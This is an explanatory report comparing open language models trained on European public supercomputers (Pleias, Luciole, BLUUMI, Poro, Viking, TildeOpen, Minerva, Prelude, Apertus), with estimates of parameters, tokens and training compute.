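Pleias 1.0, another of the Grands Challenges, is a family of small European language models trained only on openly licensed or public-domain text. According to GENCI, the models range from 350 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The text came from Common Corpus, a public collection of about 2 trillion tokens that records each document's terms of reuse. Pleias aims its models at regulated fields such as healthcare, finance and public services, where users may have to show where a model's data came from.

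Such models need little computing time. One pass through Common Corpus with the largest of them would take about 16,000 H100 hours at Luciole-1B's speed, well within the 50,000-hour limit for dynamic access. When the data is restricted, the supply of text is a bigger constraint than computing time. Hunter says that using collections like Common Corpus severely limits the number of tokens, and Linagora also used filtered web pages.

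The third language project among the Grands Challenges was Vigogne, a series of small models for French. Most of the other projects were scientific or medical. AION-1, from CNRS, has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 120 terabytes of astronomical images, spectra and measurements. It predicts the physical properties of objects in the sky, and researchers can adapt it to a new task in hours. The startup Bioptimus trained H-optimus-1 on 2 billion images of human tissue, and GENCI reports that it beat existing models on 23 biomedical tasks. GENCI doesn't say on what terms other researchers can use either model, so its report alone doesn't establish that they are open.

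### Why the later models are smaller

Jean Zay could train BLOOM more easily now than it did in 2022. The same run would take fewer than 400,000 H100 hours, less than Lucie-7B used. But few developers would now train such a large model on so little text. Training a 176-billion-parameter model on Luciole's 5 trillion tokens would need 5.3 × 10^24 operations. At Luciole-8B's efficiency, the run would take about 5.2 million H100 hours, or 40% of the partition's annual capacity. With demand at two to five times capacity, GENCI could hardly give that much to one team.

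GENCI's strategic grants are much smaller, at hundreds of thousands of hours. Half a million hours would be enough to train a model of about 17 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, which is close to the 15 billion in GENCI's description of the project. BigScience got a far larger share of the machine. Similar access to the H100 partition, with sole use for three and a half months, would supply 3.7 million hours, enough to train a model of around 125 billion parameters on the same amount of text. The maximum model size therefore depends more on how widely GENCI shares the hardware than on the hardware itself.

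That ceiling doesn't explain why two of the Luciole models have only 1 and 8 billion parameters. Linagora chose the 1-billion size for phones and other small devices and the 8-billion size for long documents. Small models also cost less to run. BigScience, by contrast, set out to match the largest models of its day.

The supply of French text is another constraint. After filtering, Linagora had about 500 billion tokens of French from the web and 225 billion from other sources, which were almost all scanned documents. French makes up 30% of Luciole's training data, or 1.5 trillion tokens, so training used the average French document about twice. Hunter doubts that anyone could train for much longer while keeping a large share of French. More GPU time would allow a bigger model, but on this evidence its training would have to repeat the French text more often or include a larger share of other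 languages.

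## Which open models were trained on the other four, and how do they compare in scale?

Developers have trained more open language models on LUMI than on JUPITER, Leonardo or Isambard-AI, beginning with a Finnish version of BLOOM. But of the four machines, Leonardo hosted the largest training run with published figures. That run produced Prelude 9B, which came out in December 2026 and took about 1.4 times as much compute as BLOOM, though less than Luciole-23B on Jean Zay. JUPITER and Isambard-AI are newer, and neither appears to have produced an open language model on that scale yet.

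### The Finnish BLOOM

BLOOM's 46 languages didn't include Finnish. TurkuNLP, a language-technology group at the University of Turku, set out to add it in one of the pilot projects that tested LUMI's GPUs. In *FinGPT*, Luukkonen, Komulainen and colleagues (2023) describe training seven Finnish models from scratch, with 186 million to 13 billion parameters. They also continued pretraining BLOOM on a mix of Finnish and BLOOM's original training text to produce BLUUMI, which has 176 billion parameters.

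According to AMD, the extra training covered 40 billion tokens and took two weeks on 192 nodes, or 768 MI250Xs. That is about 4.2 × 10^22 operations, 11% of what BLOOM's original training needed, and roughly 258,000 GPU hours. Each GPU therefore averaged about 45 teraflops of useful work, or 12% of its 16-bit peak, compared with the 32% BigScience achieved on Jean Zay's A100s.

Software probably explains much of the difference. TurkuNLP used BigScience's training framework, Megatron-DeepSpeed, which relies on kernels, small hand-tuned programs written in NVIDIA's programming system, CUDA. AMD had to convert these to its own system, ROCm. Traffic between nodes was another bottleneck until AMD's engineers helped the group install a module that gave the GPUs direct access to LUMI's network. Sampo Pyysalo of TurkuNLP told AMD that this "fundamentally changed" the group's ability to use several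 hundred nodes. In LUMI's *Research group created the largest Finnish language model ever* (2023), he put the final speed at 75–80% of what the group had thought achievable.

Finnish text was scarcer than computing time. TurkuNLP had 38 billion tokens of it, so it repeated the text about eight times to train the Finnish-only models on 300 billion tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model did better on benchmarks than the 13-billion-parameter one, which suggests that the larger model had too little text to learn from.

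### Poro, Viking and TildeOpen

TurkuNLP built its next model, Poro 34B, with Silo AI, a Finnish company now owned by AMD, and used other languages to make up for the shortage of Finnish text. *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality* (Luukkonen, Burdge and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model was trained on a trillion tokens, of which 13% were Finnish, just over half were English and about a third were code. After 100 billion tokens, it was already better at Finnish than the best Finnish-only model. The developers published the training data and scripts along with the weights.

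Poro 34B was trained on 512 MI250X GPUs at 174,378 tokens per second. At that rate, training on a trillion tokens takes 66 days and about 816,000 GPU hours, and each GPU does useful work at 18% of its peak speed. The team's reported speed works out to 25% of peak, most likely because it includes repeated calculations, as BLOOM's did.

The same partners then made the Viking models, which cover Danish, Finnish, Icelandic, Norwegian and Swedish as well as English and code. They have 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters. Silo AI's *Viking 13B* describes a new training framework for LUMI that used up to 1,024 MI250Xs at once. Silo AI says Viking 33B was trained on 2 trillion tokens. That took 6 × (33 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12), or 4.0 × 10^23 operations, about the same as BLOOM's 3.9 × 10^23.

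Viking 33B has less than a fifth of BLOOM's parameters and was trained on more than five times as much text. It also needs much less hardware to run. At 16 bits, its weights take up about 66 gigabytes and fit on one MI250X, while BLOOM needs several GPUs.

The Latvian company Tilde used LUMI to train a model of similar scale. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) report in *TildeOpen LLM* that they trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens in 34 European languages, plus code. The run used 768 MI250X GPUs for about 1.5 million GPU hours and reached 17% of peak performance, close to Poro's efficiency.

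Tilde focused mainly on the smaller languages. It had 397 billion tokens of English but fewer than 10 billion of Latvian, so it repeated the text in the scarcest languages up to two and a half times. It gave all the languages roughly equal shares at the start and end of training, and the larger languages a bigger share in the middle. For some of the smaller languages, human reviewers found up to ten times fewer errors in text from Tilde's model than in text from Google's Gemma 2. However, Tilde's model scored 60% on a translated set of exam questions, while Gemma 2 scored 69%.

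LUMI's chips can run faster than they did in these runs. In LUMI's *Scaling the pre-training of large language models of >100B parameters*, Väinö Hatanpää of CSC tested a 140-billion-parameter model and reached 42% of peak speed on 192 GPUs. On 3,072 GPUs, each GPU ran at 80% of that speed. But the test used a memory-saving technique that conflicted with other settings in the training software, so teams weren't using the technique for real models. A bug in PyTorch, the standard software library for AI, prevented a planned test on the whole machine.

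### An American model and an adapted one

The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, used LUMI to check that its training code worked equally well on AMD and NVIDIA chips. According to *OLMo* (2024), the institute trained its 7-billion-parameter model twice, on up to 1,024 of LUMI's AMD GPUs and on 216 NVIDIA A100s provided by MosaicML. The two versions had nearly identical benchmark scores after 2 trillion tokens, although the AMD chips took extra software work. OLMo is more open than most models of its time because the institute published all its training data and code, along with more than 500 intermediate versions of the model.

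For Poro 2, the Finnish developers returned to continued pretraining, starting from Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters (Zosa, Luoma and colleagues, 2025, *Continued Pretraining*). They had found that a model's ability in English best predicted how well it would learn Finnish. They trained both models on 165 billion tokens, in equal parts Finnish, English and code, with some mathematics.

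The 70-billion version took about 6.9 × 10^22 operations, a third of what Poro 34B needed. Its average score on Finnish tests rose from 60 to 64, and the smaller model's rose from 39 to 50. But Meta's licence restricts what users can do with the models, and Meta didn't publish Llama's training data, which makes it hard to preserve the model's other skills. The larger Poro 2's score on a programming test fell from 57% to 49%.

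### Leonardo

Most of Leonardo's early language models were Italian. Sapienza University of Rome announced Minerva 7B in November 2024, after more than five months of work, according to Sapienza's *The Italian way to future chatbots*. The model was trained on 2.48 trillion tokens, split almost evenly between Italian and English, plus a little code. Sapienza NLP's *Model Card for Minerva-7B-base-v1.0* credits the computing time to ISCRA, an Italian programme, so the time seems to have come from Italy's share of Leonardo rather than EuroHPC's.

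*Minerva LLMs* (Orlando, Moroni et al., 2024) argues that training from scratch gave the developers control over the vocabulary and the data. With its own vocabulary, Minerva uses 1.32 tokens per Italian word on one sample of web text, compared with 1.87 for the French model Mistral 7B. It can therefore process the same Italian text in about 30% fewer steps.

The Italian company iGenius had released Italia 9B a few months earlier. Its *Italia 9B* (2024) reports training the model from scratch on "trillions of tokens" with thousands of GPUs but gives no exact numbers. If iGenius used at least 2 trillion tokens, training took at least 1.1 × 10^23 operations, about the same as Minerva 7B. More than 90% of the text was Italian, so that total would include at least 1.8 trillion Italian tokens, compared with Sapienza's roughly 850 billion before repetition. iGenius also used synthetic text and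 material from business partners, and it may have repeated some of its data.

Almawave, another Italian company, trained the Velvet models, with 2 and 14 billion parameters, from scratch on Leonardo. In 2025 it won more computing time for a successor with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. EuroHPC JU lists similar plans for Minerva 2, which is also meant to handle images and audio.

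Prelude 9B was trained on a larger scale. It is the first official model from OpenEuroLLM, an EU-funded consortium of 20 research institutions, companies and computing centres. It was released on 3 December 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Prelude 9B*). According to OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, the consortium used 1,024 of Leonardo's GPUs to train it on about 10 trillion tokens. That comes to 5.5 × 10^23 operations, which would have taken about 1.4 million GPU hours, or eight weeks, at 30% of the GPUs' peak speed.

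English, mathematics and code make up 80% of Prelude's training text. The remaining 2 trillion tokens are in other languages, and that is as much text as Viking 33B was trained on in total. OpenEuroLLM has released the code, logs and most of the data, but so far only a base model, which continues text and can't hold a conversation. It plans to release an assistant version within weeks.

### JUPITER

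No open language model pretrained on JUPITER appears to have been released by early December 2026, though at least two European projects have time on the machine. OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced a grant of more than 10 million GPU hours across LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona. After Prelude, OpenEuroLLM started on a 32-billion-parameter model, but it hasn't said which machine it is using. Training that model on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.9 × 10^24 operations. At 30% of peak, that is about 1.8 million GPU hours on JUPITER or 5 million on Leonardo, so the grant could cover it on either.

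The other project is EuroLLM, a family of models for all the EU's official languages. It has 2 million GPU hours on JUPITER, starting in 2026, to add speech, images and video, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM*. Its developers trained the existing EuroLLM-22B on MareNostrum 5, according to CentraleSupélec's *Release of EuroLLM-22B, a large, fully open-source language model, trained in Europe*. The models from OpenGPT-X, a German project, weren't trained on JUPITER either. *Training LLMs on HPC Systems* (2025) described that project's methods five months before JUPITER's inauguration.

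JUPITER's finished AI work so far is mostly scientific. For *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026), researchers trained models of the brain's microscopic structure on 64 to 256 GPUs at a time. Together, the runs took 315,973 GPU hours and 9.4 × 10^22 operations, about three quarters of the compute used to train Lucie-7B. *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026) describes an atmospheric model trained on JUPITER and LUMI. It reports that JUPITER was still in the last stage of being built, and the team could use about 5,200 of its 5,884 nodes. Some groups also use JUPITER to study how language models learn, as in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), but they aren't trying to build one for general use.

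### Isambard-AI

Researchers have pretrained language models on Isambard-AI, but it is unclear whether anyone has trained a large general-purpose one there from scratch. The published work tends to be experimental. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes pretraining a model on historical text, and *Enhancing Linguistic Competence of Language Models through Pre-training with Language Learning Tasks* (2026) describes adding language exercises to pretraining.

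Some of the work is on AI safety. Geodesic Research got time on the machine through the AI Security Institute for *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a study of midtraining, the stage between pretraining and final tuning. Such experiments need many training runs under slightly different conditions, so smaller models suit them better.

Isambard-AI has enough hardware to train a larger model. At 30% of peak, a run the size of Viking 33B's would take about 370,000 GH200 hours, less than 1% of the machine's yearly supply. But the run would exceed the limit of AIRR's Rapid Access route 18 times over, so a team would need one of the larger awards.

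### The models side by side

The table leaves out Velvet and the smaller versions of the other models. For models that started from an existing one, it counts only the additional training.

| Model | Machine | Year | Parameters | Tokens | GPUs used | Training compute (operations) | From scratch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Jean Zay | 2022 | 176 billion | 366 billion | 384 A100 | 3.9 × 10^23 | Yes |
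| Lucie-7B | Jean Zay | 2025 | 7 billion | 3 trillion | H100, number not given | 1.3 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Luciole-23B | Jean Zay | by 2026 | 23 billion | 5 trillion | H100, number not given | 6.9 × 10^23 | Yes |
| BLUUMI | LUMI | 2023 | 176 billion | 40 billion | 768 MI250X | 4.2 × 10^22 | No, from BLOOM |
| OLMo 7B | LUMI (one of two runs) | 2024 | 7 billion | at least 2 trillion | up to 1,024 MI250X | at least 8.4 × 10^22 | Yes |
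| Poro 34B | LUMI | 2024 | 34 billion | 1 trillion | 512 MI250X | 2.0 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Viking 33B | LUMI | 2024 | 33 billion | 2 trillion | up to 1,024 MI250X | 4.0 × 10^23 | Yes |
| TildeOpen | LUMI | 2025 | 30 billion | 2 trillion | 768 MI250X | 3.6 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Poro 2 70B | LUMI | 2025 | 70 billion | 165 billion | MI250X, number not given | 6.9 × 10^22 | No, from Llama 3.1 |
| Italia 9B | Leonardo | 2024 | 9 billion | "trillions" | "thousands" of A100 | probably over 10^23 | Yes |
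| Minerva 7B | Leonardo | 2024 | 7 billion | 2.5 trillion | A100, number not given | 1.0 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Prelude 9B | Leonardo | 2026 | 9 billion | 10 trillion | 1,024 A100 | 5.5 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Apertus 70B | Alps (Switzerland) | 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | GH200 | 6.3 × 10^24 | Yes |

Jean Zay, the smallest of the five machines, has therefore trained the model with the most compute, Luciole-23B, although that model used only about a quarter more than Prelude 9B. The four largest runs since BLOOM, on three machines, each used between 3.6 and 6.9 × 10^23 operations. LUMI and Leonardo have more than three times Jean Zay's peak 16-bit performance, but developers haven't used it to train proportionally bigger models.

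Apertus, in the last row, shows what one project can train with a large part of a public European machine. Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained it on Alps, which uses the same GH200 modules as JUPITER and Isambard-AI. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) calls it a first for academia at 70 billion parameters. Apertus took about nine times as much compute as Luciole-23B. At 30% of peak, the same run would need about 5.9 million GPU hours on H100s or GH200s. That is 46% of what Jean Zay's H100 partition can supply in a year, 12% of what Isambard-AI can supply and 3% of what JUPITER can.
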